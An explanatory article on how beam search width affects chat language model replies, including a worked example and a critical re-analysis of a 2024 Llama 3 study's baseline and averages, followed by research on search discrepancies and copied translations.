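# Beam search width in chat language models and its effect on how well replies suit people

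## What is beam search, and what does its width change?

Beam search is a decoding method, a procedure for turning a language model's probabilities for what might come next into a reply. It is one of the oldest such methods. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) credits it to Lowerre's work of 1976, and it later became the default in machine translation. Beam search builds several partial texts in parallel, drops the weaker ones at each step and returns the best finished text. The number of partial texts it keeps is called the beam width, written k, or the number of beams.

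Interest in beam width for chat systems comes largely from one experiment. *Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs* (Furniturewala, Jaidka and Sharma, 2024) tested Llama 3, Meta's language model, by having it write the next message in recorded human conversations. On average, its messages were closest to the human ones with two beams, and adding more beams reduced the gain. Whether narrow beams therefore suit people better depends on two separate questions, what the extra beams do to a reply and what it means for a reply to suit someone.

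### From next-token probabilities to the score of a reply

Language models work in tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out, the model reads the text so far and computes one number z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these numbers into probabilities:

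p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The results are all positive and sum to one. A token whose z is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. One entry in the vocabulary is the end-of-sequence token, which the model produces to end its reply.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (Neubig, 2017) uses the example "she went home". Its probability is the probability of "she" at the start, times that of "went" after "she", times that of "home" after "she went", times that of the end-of-sequence token after all three words. The last factor distinguishes the complete sentence from the start of a longer one, such as "she went home early".

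Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs add logarithms instead. For a reply y to a prompt x, the sequence log-probability is

log p(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

This sum is the standard score in beam search. Every term is zero or negative, so a score closer to zero indicates a more probable text, and adding a token can never raise the score. Many programs compensate for this with length normalisation, which divides the score by a power of the text's length.

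The mode is the complete text with the highest probability. Checking every possible text to find it is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^94 different sequences of twenty tokens. The usual shortcuts for such problems don't help either, because each token's probability depends on all the text before it, not just the last word or two.

### Greedy decoding, sampling and beam search

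Greedy decoding takes the single most probable token at every step. It takes little compute, but it can never revise a choice. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens* that greedy decoding therefore never reaches a very probable word that comes just after an improbable one.

Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different replies. Neubig recommends it for dialogue systems, where an identical answer every time would be monotonous. Most systems restrict the draw. Top-k sampling draws from only the k most probable tokens (this k is unrelated to beam width), while nucleus or top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. A temperature setting makes the distribution flatter or more peaked before the draw.

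Beam search involves no chance, like greedy decoding, but it delays commitment. It runs as follows:

1. Begin with the prompt and an empty reply, whose score is 0.
2. Expand every partial text in the beam by every token in the vocabulary.
3. Score each extension by adding the new token's log-probability to the running total.
4. Rank all the extensions together, keep the k best and discard the rest permanently.
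5. Stop extending any text that has reached its end-of-sequence token.
6. Repeat from step 2 until enough texts have finished or the reply reaches a length limit, then return the finished text with the highest score.

Step 4 ranks all the extensions together, so one partial text may supply all k survivors and another none. With four beams and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the search ranks 200,000 extensions for each new token, and the model processes four partial texts where greedy decoding processes one.

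Published versions differ in how they treat finished texts at step 5. In the pseudocode of *Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020), a finished text keeps one of the k places in the beam unless newer extensions displace it. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) moves finished texts to a separate list, where nothing can displace them, and ends the search once the list holds k. *Noisy Parallel Approximate Decoding for Conditional Recurrent Language Model* (2016) narrows the beam by one place each time a text finishes. Two programs with the same model and the same k can therefore return different replies, which may explain some disagreements between experiments about small effects of width.

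### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "How was your weekend?" and every reply has exactly three tokens, counting a comma as a token. The end-of-sequence token then has a probability of 1, so it doesn't change the score. For the first token, the model gives "Good" a probability of 0.50, "It" 0.30 and "Splendid" 0.13, and all other openings share the remaining 0.07. The table shows the best continuation of each opening. Every other continuation, at the second or third step, has a probability of at most 0.20, which is too low for it to be kept after ranking. The numbers are invented for illustration.

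| Reply | First token | Second token | Third token | Probability of reply | Log-probability | Width that returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good, thanks" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.100 | −2.30 | 1 |
| "It was fun" | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.116 | −2.16 | 2 |
| "Splendid, thanks" | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.126 | −2.07 | 3 |

With k = 1, which is greedy decoding, the search keeps only "Good" and ends with a sequence of probability 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.100.

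With k = 2, beam search keeps both "Good" and "It" after the first token. After the second token, "Good," still leads "It was", with a probability of 0.200 against 0.165. The third token reverses the order. "Good, thanks" falls to 0.100 and "It was fun" falls only to 0.116, so the search returns "It was fun".

With k = 3, the search keeps "Splendid" after the first token, though it ranks third. It ranks third again after the second token, at 0.127, but is well above any extension outside the table. The third token barely lowers its probability, and it finishes first at 0.126. No reply outside the table can exceed 0.100, so "Splendid, thanks" is the mode, and a fourth beam would not change the result.

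The most probable reply thus begins with the least likely of the three openings. Starting with "Splendid" lowers the log probability by 2.04 at the first token but by only 0.03 over the next two, because the model gives nearly all the probability to one continuation. Starting with "Good" lowers it by 0.69 at first and then by another 1.61, because the probability is spread over many continuations. Furniturewala and colleagues mention, when they introduce beam search, that it can produce texts that open with improbable tokens and still have the highest probability overall.

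If replies were sampled from the same model, half would open with "Good" and about one in eight with "Splendid", whereas beam search with k = 3 opens with "Splendid" every time. This example was invented to show the difference, so it is not evidence of how often such cases arise in real models.

### What a wider beam does not guarantee

A wider beam usually finds a text at least as probable as a narrower one does, but this is not guaranteed. Wang and colleagues describe beam search as consistently finding more probable texts than greedy decoding, but a small example in the lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) shows how the search can fail.

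The vocabulary in that example has three symbols, a, b and c, and every text has three tokens. Greedy decoding starts with a (0.5), continues with a (0.4) and ends with a (0.9), for a total probability of 0.18. A beam of two also keeps c, which has probability 0.45, as a first token. After c, the symbols a and b each have probability 0.45, so "c a" and "c b" both have a total of 0.2025. The beam keeps these two and drops the greedy path "a a", which has 0.20. Neither "c a" nor "c b" has a next token as likely as the 0.9 that followed "a a", so the search returns "c a a" with a probability of 0.14175, lower than that of the greedy text.

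Beam search becomes an exact search for the mode only as k grows without limit. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) points out that at any practical width, beam search is not guaranteed to return the mode or even come near it. The lecture notes offer a partial remedy, which is to run the search at every width up to some maximum and keep the most probable result. This takes more computation, but the result is never less probable than what a narrower beam would find.

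The width controls how far down the ranking a partial text can fall and still be kept. A text that stays near the top at most steps will probably survive even in a narrow beam, but one like "Splendid, thanks", which trails until the last token, needs a wider one. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), widths of two to five are usually enough in practice, the gains from more beams tend to diminish, and sampling is now the more common choice for open-ended text. Wang and colleagues consider beam search less suited to dialogue than to translation or summarisation, because the appropriate length of a conversational reply varies so much.

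### Chat tuning and reward models

The probabilities that beam search adds up depend on the model's training. Pretraining on a large body of text yields a base model, which does little except continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation starts with George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling statute and some calendar facts. In chat tuning, developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it first on instructions paired with suitable answers, and then usually on human preferences. Lambert describes this second stage as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

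Preference training often uses a reward model. People choose between two replies to the same prompt, and from many such choices the reward model learns to give each reply a number, r, that reflects how much people would like it. Under the usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people choose reply A over reply B is 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), so a reply that scores one point higher is chosen about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model to make high-reward replies more probable, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. With either method, ordinary beam search ranks texts by log-probability alone, so preference training affects the search only by changing those probabilities.

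### Human-likeness and human preference

A reply can suit people by resembling what a person would have written at that point in the conversation (human-likeness), or by being the one people choose when they see it beside another (human preference). The reply's log-probability doesn't measure either of these. To measure the human-likeness of "It was fun", one can compare it with messages people actually sent when somebody asked about their weekend. To measure human preference, one can show it to people next to "Splendid, thanks" and ask which they would rather receive.

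*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes human behaviour, a probability distribution over the answers people give, from human preference, a score attached to each answer. If a model already reproduces the distribution, training it towards higher-scoring answers must move it away from that distribution, unless people like all the answers equally. Suppose six in ten people describe their weekend in three words, four in ten tell a story, and readers prefer the stories. A model trained towards the readers' preference will tell stories more often than people do.

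Their experiments support this. They trained two chat-tuned models, one of them Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on human-written answers from online forums, either weighting every answer equally or giving extra weight to the answers readers had voted for. The extra weight made the models fit readers' preferences better, but it also lowered the probability they gave to unseen human answers, in all four combinations of model and forum. Giving extra weight to unpopular answers also lowered that probability, as did shuffling the weights at random. Favouring some answers over others is therefore enough to cause the loss, whether or not people dislike human-sounding answers.

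Direct comparisons also show that people don't always prefer the text that seems more human. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues removed over-explained passages from AI-written answers and compared the revised versions with real answers from question-and-answer sites. Judges preferred the revised answers in 67.4% of judgements, even though they more often took the real ones for human writing. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), annotators preferred human text when they could clearly tell its source and otherwise tended to favour machine text, so beliefs about authorship may also influence the choice.

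The gap can be small, and its direction can vary. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, the preferred replies were about 4% less human-like in tone than the rejected ones, but for greetings they were about 3% more human-like. A question about someone's weekend is arguably closer to a greeting than to a request for information, so findings about small talk may not apply to other conversations with a chatbot, or vice versa.

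Researchers use the word "alignment" in two senses. Lambert uses it to mean training a model towards what people prefer, while Furniturewala and colleagues use it to mean how closely a model's messages resemble a person's. All six of their measures compare a generated message with the one a person sent at the same turn, and nobody in their experiment chose between two replies.

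## What did the study of Llama 3 conversations with two to eight beams find?

Furniturewala and colleagues argued that chatbots trained mostly on web text, and then trained to be helpful assistants, tend to sound more like informational writing than like people talking. They asked whether changing only the decoding method could bring a model's messages closer to real conversation. Their paper appeared as a preprint in July 2024, and they presented it a month later at WASSA, a workshop on computational approaches to subjectivity and sentiment. The figures below come from the preprint.

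### The conversations and the models

The experiment used two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, the base model and the chat-tuned Llama 3 Instruct. Both generated messages for two collections of human conversations.

The first collection, BOLT, contains text messages and online chats between English speakers who were talking with no set purpose. The messages average about ten words. The researchers used 2,640 of these conversations, which had 5 to 125 turns. The second, CraigslistBargains, contains conversations in which crowd workers played buyer and seller and negotiated the price of a real listing on Craigslist, a classified-advertising site. The researchers used 5,357 of these, with 5 to 28 turns.

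The researchers gave a model the opening turns of a conversation and the name of the next speaker, and the model wrote that speaker's next message. They compared it with the message the person actually sent, and repeated this turn by turn.

The study changed one decoding setting at a time and compared each variation with a baseline it describes as greedy decoding. It tested beam search with 2, 4, 6 and 8 beams, top-k sampling from up to 70 tokens, and nucleus sampling at thresholds up to 1.

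### Six measures of resemblance

The researchers computed six measures for each pair of messages and averaged them over each conversation.

| Measure | What it compares | Closer match |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 21 features, such as hedging, gratitude and deference | Lower |
| Negotiation | 8 linguistic cues, such as claims, premises and comparisons | Lower |
| Self-concept | A classifier's predictions of autonomy, competence and relatedness | Lower |
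| Empathy | A classifier's prediction of empathic concern | Lower |
| Verbosity | The absolute difference in length | Lower |
| Semantic similarity | BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in context | Higher |

The first four measures are cross-entropies, usually defined as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If the human message shows empathic concern and the classifier gives the generated message a 0.8 probability of showing it, the cross-entropy is 0.22. At a probability of 0.5, it rises to 0.69. According to the paper, most of its features are coded as zeros and ones, but a probability of zero for the right answer would make the cross-entropy infinite. The program must therefore have limited the penalty. Because the paper doesn't explain how, it is hard to say what a fall from 0.099 to 0.093 means for a conversation.

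The two classifiers are also imperfect. The empathy classifier was trained on 1,860 short texts and reached an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 means no errors. The self-concept classifier reached 0.83, but it was trained only on BOLT messages, and the paper doesn't report a separate test of it on haggling.

### The published results

Furniturewala and colleagues report the average change from the baseline over all six measures, both models and both collections. A positive number means a closer match to the human messages. Two beams improved on the baseline by 3.82% and four beams by 1.37%. Six beams did worse than the baseline, at −2.33%, and eight beams were nearly level with it, at +0.21%. The researchers conclude that fewer beams give better alignment, by which they mean resemblance to the human messages. They suggest that the best method is probably a small number of beams with nucleus sampling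 at a low threshold, though their tables contain no test of the two combined.

The averages come without margins of error, but the top-k sampling results in the same table give a rough idea of how much noise to expect. For sampling from 20 to 70 tokens, the changes range from −5.02% to +2.99% in no particular order, and the paper treats them as showing no trend. That spread of 8 percentage points is larger than the spread of about 6 across the four beam widths, so the differences between beam widths could also be noise.

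The researchers also fitted a regression for each measure, allowing for differences between the models and between the collections. The number of beams had a significant effect on only two measures, with a positive coefficient for negotiation and a negative one for verbosity. According to the paper, a positive coefficient means better alignment, so more beams would have brought the negotiation cues closer to the human ones and moved the lengths further away. A straight-line model cannot detect a peak at two beams, so these regressions don't directly support the main finding.

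The signs of the regression coefficients are also in some doubt. Read in the same way, they imply that a higher nucleus threshold improves three of the measures, but the paper concludes that lower thresholds are better. They also imply that politeness and length match the human messages less well as a conversation goes on, but the paper's turn-by-turn curves show both improving. Both conflicts disappear if the coefficients describe the raw scores, on which lower is better. In that case, more beams would have made the negotiation cues match the human messages less well and the lengths match them better.

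The detailed scores in the paper's appendix don't show which reading is right. Between two and eight beams, the difference in length grows for both models, as the paper's reading implies, but their negotiation scores also get worse, as the other reading implies.

### Obscure words and longer texts

The paper explains the result in one sentence of its conclusion. It states without qualification that using more beams brings more obscure, lower-probability words into a message and that this worsens alignment. It adds that this is "possibly" because obscure words and longer texts undo the advantages of more beams.

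Neither half of this explanation follows from the measurements. None of the six measures how rare a message's words are. A message full of obscure words might well score lower on semantic similarity, but so would an ordinary message about something else. It is also unclear why beam search would choose rare words, since it looks for probable texts, and Wang and colleagues associate deterministic methods with predictable wording. The paper gives a similar explanation for nucleus sampling, where alignment falls by 2.67% at a threshold of 1, which lets even the least likely tokens through. That is plausible for sampling, which draws some unlikely tokens by chance, but beam search would have to favour them for some other reason.

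The verbosity measure records how much a reply differs in length from what the person wrote, but not whether it is longer or shorter. If a person wrote ten words, replies of four and sixteen words would get the same score because both differ by six. If most replies at some width were too short, longer ones would improve the score. A worse score at eight beams could therefore mean longer replies, shorter replies or a mixture. The published values, mostly around 0.2, can't be plain word counts, so the researchers must have rescaled them in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

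The paper does not report, for each beam width, the average length of the replies or the average frequency of their words in ordinary English. These two figures would have tested its explanation directly. The explanation is best read as a hypothesis about why the scores changed, and it holds only if the beam width caused the change.

### The baseline may not have been greedy

The paper's tables suggest that its baseline was unusual, which would distort every percentage in the paper because each one is a change from that baseline.

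Top-k sampling with k = 1 and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0 both always choose the most probable token, so they should match a greedy baseline exactly. In the tables, however, they differ from it by +1.64% and +2.35%, respectively. The second difference is larger than the published gain from four beams and more than half the gain from two.

The detailed scores make the mismatch clearer. For the Instruct model, the two greedy settings have the same scores on five measures and differ by 0.001 on the sixth. Both score 0.203 for verbosity, compared with 0.232 for the baseline. For the base model, both score 0.481 for semantic similarity, compared with 0.553 for the baseline. These two settings were probably greedy, and the baseline was probably something else.

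A software default could be responsible. Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*, the guide to a widely used library for running language models, explains that a model can come with saved decoding settings, which the user can override. The settings file in amew0's *llama3-8b*, a user's copy of the base model, turns sampling on, with a temperature of 0.6 and a nucleus threshold of 0.9. The example code for the Instruct model in Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* uses the same values. If the researchers didn't override such settings, their baseline messages were sampled at random. The two greedy settings would have stayed greedy because only one token could be drawn at each step, which fits the pattern in the tables.

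The beam results would then be in doubt too. According to Hugging Face, the library combines beam search with random draws when sampling is on and the number of beams is above one. The experiment would have tested that combination, and ordinary beam search might behave differently. This remains a guess, because Furniturewala and colleagues don't name their software, and their stated temperature of 1.0 doesn't match the 0.6 in those files.

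### The two models separately

Readers can recompute the averages from each model's scores in the appendix. Each average is the mean percentage improvement over the baseline across six measures. A decrease counts as an improvement on the first five, and an increase counts as an improvement on semantic similarity.

| Beams | Published average | Instruct model, recomputed | Base model, recomputed | Mean of the two models |
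|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.82% | +2.2% | +4.2% | +3.2% |
| 4 | +1.37% | +3.1% | +2.0% | +2.6% |
| 6 | −2.33% | +4.4% | −6.3% | −0.9% |
| 8 | +0.21% | −0.1% | −2.4% | −1.3% |

The last column doesn't reproduce the published averages. The same beam width does best in both, but in the last column four beams come much closer to two, and eight fall below the baseline. The researchers may have computed percentages for each collection of conversations before averaging, but this can't be checked from the appendix. The published figures also conflict with one another. At a nucleus threshold of 0.5, the main table gives an average change of −1.80%, while the appendix text gives improvements of 3.73% for the base model and 1.40% for the Instruct model. The recomputation gives 3.8% and 1.4%, so its method is probably close to the one used for the appendix.

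The recomputed averages follow different trends in the two models, although Furniturewala and colleagues call the trends identical. The base model does best with two beams and falls well below the baseline with six. The Instruct model improves steadily up to six beams and loses the whole gain at eight. The drop at six beams in the published average therefore comes entirely from the base model. With this way of averaging, six is the best of the four widths for the Instruct model, which is the one that resembles a real chat system.

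That is no reason to recommend six beams, because nearly all of the Instruct model's gain comes from the negotiation measure, which falls from 0.099 at the baseline to 0.073 at six beams. This drop of 0.026 counts as a 26% improvement because the starting value is so small. Without negotiation, the Instruct model's average changes at the four widths are +1.4%, +1.3%, 0.0% and +0.8%, which is close to no effect. Self-concept stays within 0.001 of its baseline of 0.666 at all four widths, so it contributes almost nothing to the average.

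The negotiation measure is also unstable. For the base model, it is 0.082 with top-k sampling from one token and 0.073 with a nucleus threshold of 0, although the two settings should produce the same text. This difference of 0.009 is about a third of the change behind the Instruct model's best result.

With two beams, the base model's messages were 16% less similar in meaning to the human ones than the baseline messages were. They still did better on average because their lengths and negotiation cues each matched about 19% better. Whether that makes them more human-like overall depends on how much one cares about a message's meaning compared with its length.

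Since the baseline is suspect, it makes sense to repeat the calculation with the two greedy settings in its place.

| Beams | Instruct, against top-k with one token | Instruct, against nucleus threshold 0 | Base, against top-k with one token | Base, against nucleus threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.7% | +0.9% | +3.9% | +1.6% |
| 4 | +1.7% | +1.8% | +1.0% | −1.8% |
| 6 | +2.8% | +2.9% | −7.0% | −10.0% |
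| 8 | −1.6% | −1.5% | −2.2% | −4.6% |

The ranking of the widths stays the same in both models, with two beams still best for the base model and six for the Instruct model. But the sizes of the effects depend heavily on the baseline. The gain from two beams shrinks to less than 1% for the Instruct model, and for the base model it is either 3.9% or 1.6%, depending on which of two supposedly identical settings is the baseline. That choice also determines whether four beams help or harm the base model.

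Whether wider beams appear to worsen a single measure can also depend on the comparison. With eight beams, the Instruct model's verbosity score is 0.231, practically the same as the baseline's 0.232 but 14% worse than the 0.203 for greedy decoding.

These tables offer, at most, weak evidence that the base model's messages resembled human ones less with six or eight beams than with two. They don't establish which beam width is best for the chat-tuned model.

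### Small talk and haggling

The two collections were meant to represent different kinds of conversation. The generated messages stayed close in meaning to the human ones throughout the haggling conversations, but drifted away from them as the BOLT chats went on. Furniturewala and colleagues attribute this difference to haggling having a goal. A chat between friends can turn to almost anything, but when a seller has asked for $200 and a buyer has offered $150, there are only a few sensible things to say next, and the model is likely to find one of them.

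On BOLT, the negotiation cues came closer to the human ones as conversations grew longer, while on CraigslistBargains they soon levelled off. Politeness, self-concept, empathy and length improved with more turns in both collections. The researchers conclude that more context helps a model imitate the speakers.

This contrast ought to matter for beam width. If a goal leaves only a few probable replies, a wider search should often find the same one as a narrow search, while in small talk a wider search has more alternatives to compare. The paper doesn't report the beam widths separately for each collection, so it doesn't show whether two beams suit small talk, haggling or both. Its curves for BOLT and CraigslistBargains combine all the beam widths into one line, and its tables combine the two collections. In both collections, beam search as a whole stayed closer to the human messages than top-k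 sampling did on most measures.

Comparison with a single human message also penalizes small talk more. Someone who hears "How was your weekend?" might mention a film, a cold or a visit from their parents. If this person had a cold and the model writes about a film, the model gets a poor score for a plausible human answer. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by checking both the average style of a model's answers and how much the answers vary between people responding to the same question. Ordinary beam search involves no chance, so it cannot reproduce that variation at any width.

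### Resemblance, preference and later tests

The paper opens by suggesting that better decoding settings could make chatbots more natural and engaging, but nobody rated the generated messages, so its results concern only resemblance.

Furniturewala and colleagues count any departure from the human speaker's politeness as a loss. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), however, evaluators preferred language models' responses to ones people had written for the same communicative goals in 66% of trials. The preference for the models' responses was above chance for all four goals, by about 8 percentage points for the default goal and 22 for the informative one. Evaluators might have chosen a chatbot's responses less often if it had copied the human ones more closely.

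In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, annotators preferred even the unrevised AI answers in 60.4% of judgements, although these answers seemed less human to them than the real answers in 93.3% of comparisons. The 100 annotators answered both questions together, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

Yuan and colleagues built scores that distinguish human-written answers from a chat-tuned model's answers almost without error, then applied them to three collections of human preference judgements. The more human-like answer was only slightly more likely to be preferred, and among answers of similar length the relation vanished or reversed. So even if the Llama 3 tables had shown a much clearer gain in human-likeness from two beams, that would not show that people like the replies better. Some readers do value a human tone. One participant in *HumT DumT* chose a reply that opened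 by praising the question, explaining that it was "more human and friendly".

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the Llama 3 experiment. The nearest later test is in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), which used the same four beam widths to write statements for groups with differing opinions. Its search maximised a score called EPPL, rather than ordinary log-probability. EPPL is based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model.

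A language model acting as judge gave the statements an average rank of 3.13 with two beams, 2.80 with four, 3.13 with six and 3.93 with eight, where lower is better. EPPL was best with four beams when Gemma computed it and with six when Llama did. Eight beams did worst on all three measures, and two beams was never the best. The test covered only five scenarios with three runs each, and some scores varied widely between runs. The results suggest that eight beams can be too many for some scores and tasks, but they don't support two as the best number.

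## Do wider beams put unlikely words into a reply?

Wider beams can put unlikely tokens into a reply, even though beam search looks for probable text. It scores the text as a whole, so an unlikely token can survive if the tokens after it are probable enough to make up for it. In the experiments that measured this, most of the unlikely tokens appeared near the start of a text, and the very unlikely ones appeared mainly with beams much wider than the two to eight in the Llama 3 study. Many were ordinary words in unexpected places.

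### Surprisal and search discrepancy

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability in its context:

s_t = −log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a surprisal of 3.00. The surprisals of a text's tokens add up to its log-probability with the sign reversed, so the most probable text has the lowest total surprisal.

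A high surprisal doesn't mean that the search passed over something better. At the start of a story, hundreds of words may be plausible, and even the best of them may have a probability of only 0.05. The search discrepancy measures how far the chosen token falls short of the most probable one:

d_t = max_v log p(v | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)) − log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

The discrepancy is zero when the search takes the most probable token, so it is zero throughout text produced by greedy search. Cohen (2021), in *Empirical Models of Heuristic Search in AI Planning and Neural Sequence Decoding*, gives an example from the translation of "How are you?" into French. After "comment", the most probable next word is "vas", with a log-probability of −0.69. The word "est" has −0.92 and "venu" has −2.99, so their discrepancies, measured from "vas", are 0.23 and 2.30. The second figure means that "venu"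 is a tenth as probable as "vas".

### How later tokens compensate for an unlikely one

Beam search can still choose a reply with an unlikely opening if the later tokens have low enough surprisal to make up for it. Meister and colleagues call this a compensatory decision. In the invented weekend example, "Splendid" has 1.35 more surprisal than "Good" as the first token, but the next two tokens have 1.58 less in total than those after "Good".

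Later tokens can make up for only so much of an unlikely token's surprisal, because surprisal can't fall below zero. They can save at most the total surprisal of the corresponding part of the competing reply, which is little if that part is short and predictable. A large gap in probability between the chosen token and its alternative also adds far more surprisal than a small gap. *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO* (2025), which used beam search with small models for algebra, notes that taking a token with probability 0.1 over one with 0.9 adds about as much extra surprisal as taking 0.45 over 0.55 eleven times in a row.

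Beam width strictly limits how low a token can rank and still appear in a reply. If a token ranks ninth among the possible continuations of a partial text, a beam search of width eight will drop it, because eight better continuations of the same text come before it. Every token in the reply is therefore one of the model's top eight choices at that point. Sampling from the full vocabulary can pick a token of any rank.

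Every candidate for the first token extends the same empty reply, so the search keeps the k most probable openings, even very unlikely ones. If the model gives one opening a probability of 0.98, a beam of eight still keeps seven others, which share at most 0.02. From the second token on, the search ranks their continuations against those of the leading opening. An unlikely first token also has the most text after it, so later tokens have the most opportunity to make up for its low probability. Both facts suggest that large discrepancies should be most common near the start.

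Cohen points to two known weaknesses that may explain why a model is so sure of what follows an unlikely opening. One is label bias. The probabilities at each step must sum to one, so the continuations of a bad opening share as much probability as those of a good one, and the score can't fall later simply because the opening was a mistake. The other is exposure bias. In training, the model continues only text from its training data, so it may rely too heavily on a strange opening it produced itself and follow it with a familiar phrase.

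### Measurements at widths from 1 to 250

Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, looked for this pattern in translation, summarisation and image captioning. According to Cohen's thesis, the tests covered 3,003 English sentences to translate into German, 3,003 to translate into French, 1,751 texts to summarise and 5,000 images to caption.

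The researchers scored translations and captions with BLEU, which measures how many sequences of one to four words a text shares with human-written versions. For summaries, they used ROUGE-1, which compares single words. Higher scores are better on both. The table shows the scores for ordinary beam search and for a version that forbids any token whose discrepancy exceeds a limit.

| Task | Largest discrepancy allowed | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 25 | k = 100 | k = 250 |
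|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | No limit | 25.27 | 26.00 | 26.11 | 25.11 | 23.09 | 21.38 |
| English to German | 1.5 | 25.27 | 26.00 | 26.18 | 26.18 | 26.22 | 26.29 |
| English to French | No limit | 40.15 | 40.77 | 40.83 | 40.52 | 38.64 | 35.03 |
| English to French | 2.0 | 40.15 | 40.78 | 40.86 | 40.98 | 41.05 | 41.06 |
| Summarisation | No limit | 33.56 | 34.22 | 34.16 | 34.01 | 33.67 | 33.23 |
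| Summarisation | 0.85 | 33.56 | 34.27 | 34.29 | 34.43 | 34.33 | 34.32 |
| Captioning | No limit | 29.66 | 32.36 | 31.96 | 30.04 | 29.87 | 29.79 |
| Captioning | 0.45 | 29.66 | 32.24 | 32.33 | 32.36 | 32.35 | 32.35 |

With no limit, three and five beams scored higher than greedy decoding on every task. Scores were lower at 25 beams and kept falling with more. At 250 beams, only the captions still scored higher than with greedy decoding, and only slightly.

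Wider beams produced texts with more and larger discrepancies near the start, while later positions changed little. In the German translations, the average discrepancy at the first token rose from 0.07 with five beams to 0.77 with 250.

The compensation is clearest in the captions. Almost all of them begin with "a", so the unlikely token usually comes second. Under greedy decoding, the first two tokens had an average log-probability of −1.48 and the rest of the caption −6.98. With 250 beams, the figures were −2.08 and −4.01. The wider beam thus lowered the log-probability of the first two tokens by 0.60 and raised that of the rest by 2.97, although a small part of the gain may come from the 250-beam captions being slightly shorter.

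An unlikely first token doesn't necessarily make a translation worse. With five beams, 386 of the 3,003 German translations started with something other than the most probable token. Of these, 200 scored better than the greedy translation of the same sentence and 169 scored worse. The average discrepancy across all 3,003 translations was 0.07, so the average among these 386 must have been about 0.5, which corresponds to a token a little over half as probable as the first choice. At this width, the search mostly chose between close alternatives. As the beam widened further, much larger early discrepancies appeared, nearly all of them in translations that scored worse than the greedy ones.

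With three beams, the system never produced a summary of the form "[day of the week]'s sports scoreboard". It produced 17 with 25 beams and 19 with 100, though none of the human summaries contained the phrase. At 100 beams, the average discrepancy at the first token of these summaries was about 3.6, which made that token about a thirty-seventh as probable as the model's first choice. But nearly 3,000 texts in the training data had a summary of this form, so the rest was highly probable once the day of the week was in place.

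To test whether large discrepancies caused the decline, Cohen and Beck forbade them. They chose the limits in the table using separate data. A limit of 1.5 excludes tokens less than 22% as probable as the most probable token, and a limit of 0.45 excludes those less than 64% as probable. With these limits the decline essentially disappeared, and search with 250 beams scored about as well as ordinary beam search at its best width, or slightly better. The same happened in translation from English to Chinese, where the score for ordinary beam search fell from 33.17 with three beams to 29.61 with 250, but was 33.50 with 250 beams and a limit of 1.0.

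Another, simpler rule allowed only the two or three most probable continuations of each partial text. It worked about as well for translation and summarisation, but caption scores still fell from 32.52 with three beams to 30.87 with 250.

This is good evidence that the decline depends on large discrepancies, because the models and test data stayed the same. It doesn't show that every large discrepancy is bad, since the limit blocks good and bad branches alike. The limit also did more to prevent the decline than to improve the text. At 250 beams, its largest gain over the best ordinary beam was 0.33 points, in the translations into Chinese.

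### Copied sentences

Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) had already identified one such branch in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*. Translation systems learn from millions of sentence pairs, many collected automatically from the web. In the two collections the researchers examined, 1.1% to 2.0% of the supposed translations were largely copies of the original sentence.

The English-to-French model had learned to sometimes copy the English sentence instead of translating it. It gave the first English word a low probability as the start of a translation, roughly equal to the rate of copies in the training data. After three copied tokens, however, it was almost certain to continue copying.

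A calculation with invented numbers shows how a copy can be more probable than a good translation. If the first copied token has a probability of 0.02 and each of the next 19 has a probability of 0.99, the whole copy has a probability of about 0.017. A good translation of the same length, with a probability of 0.8 for every token, has a probability of about 0.012. The search will find the copy only if the beam is wide enough to keep its first token.

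Even a model that matched its training data perfectly could rank a copy of the source sentence above every translation. Ott and colleagues point out that a sentence may have so many good translations that no single one is as probable as the copy.

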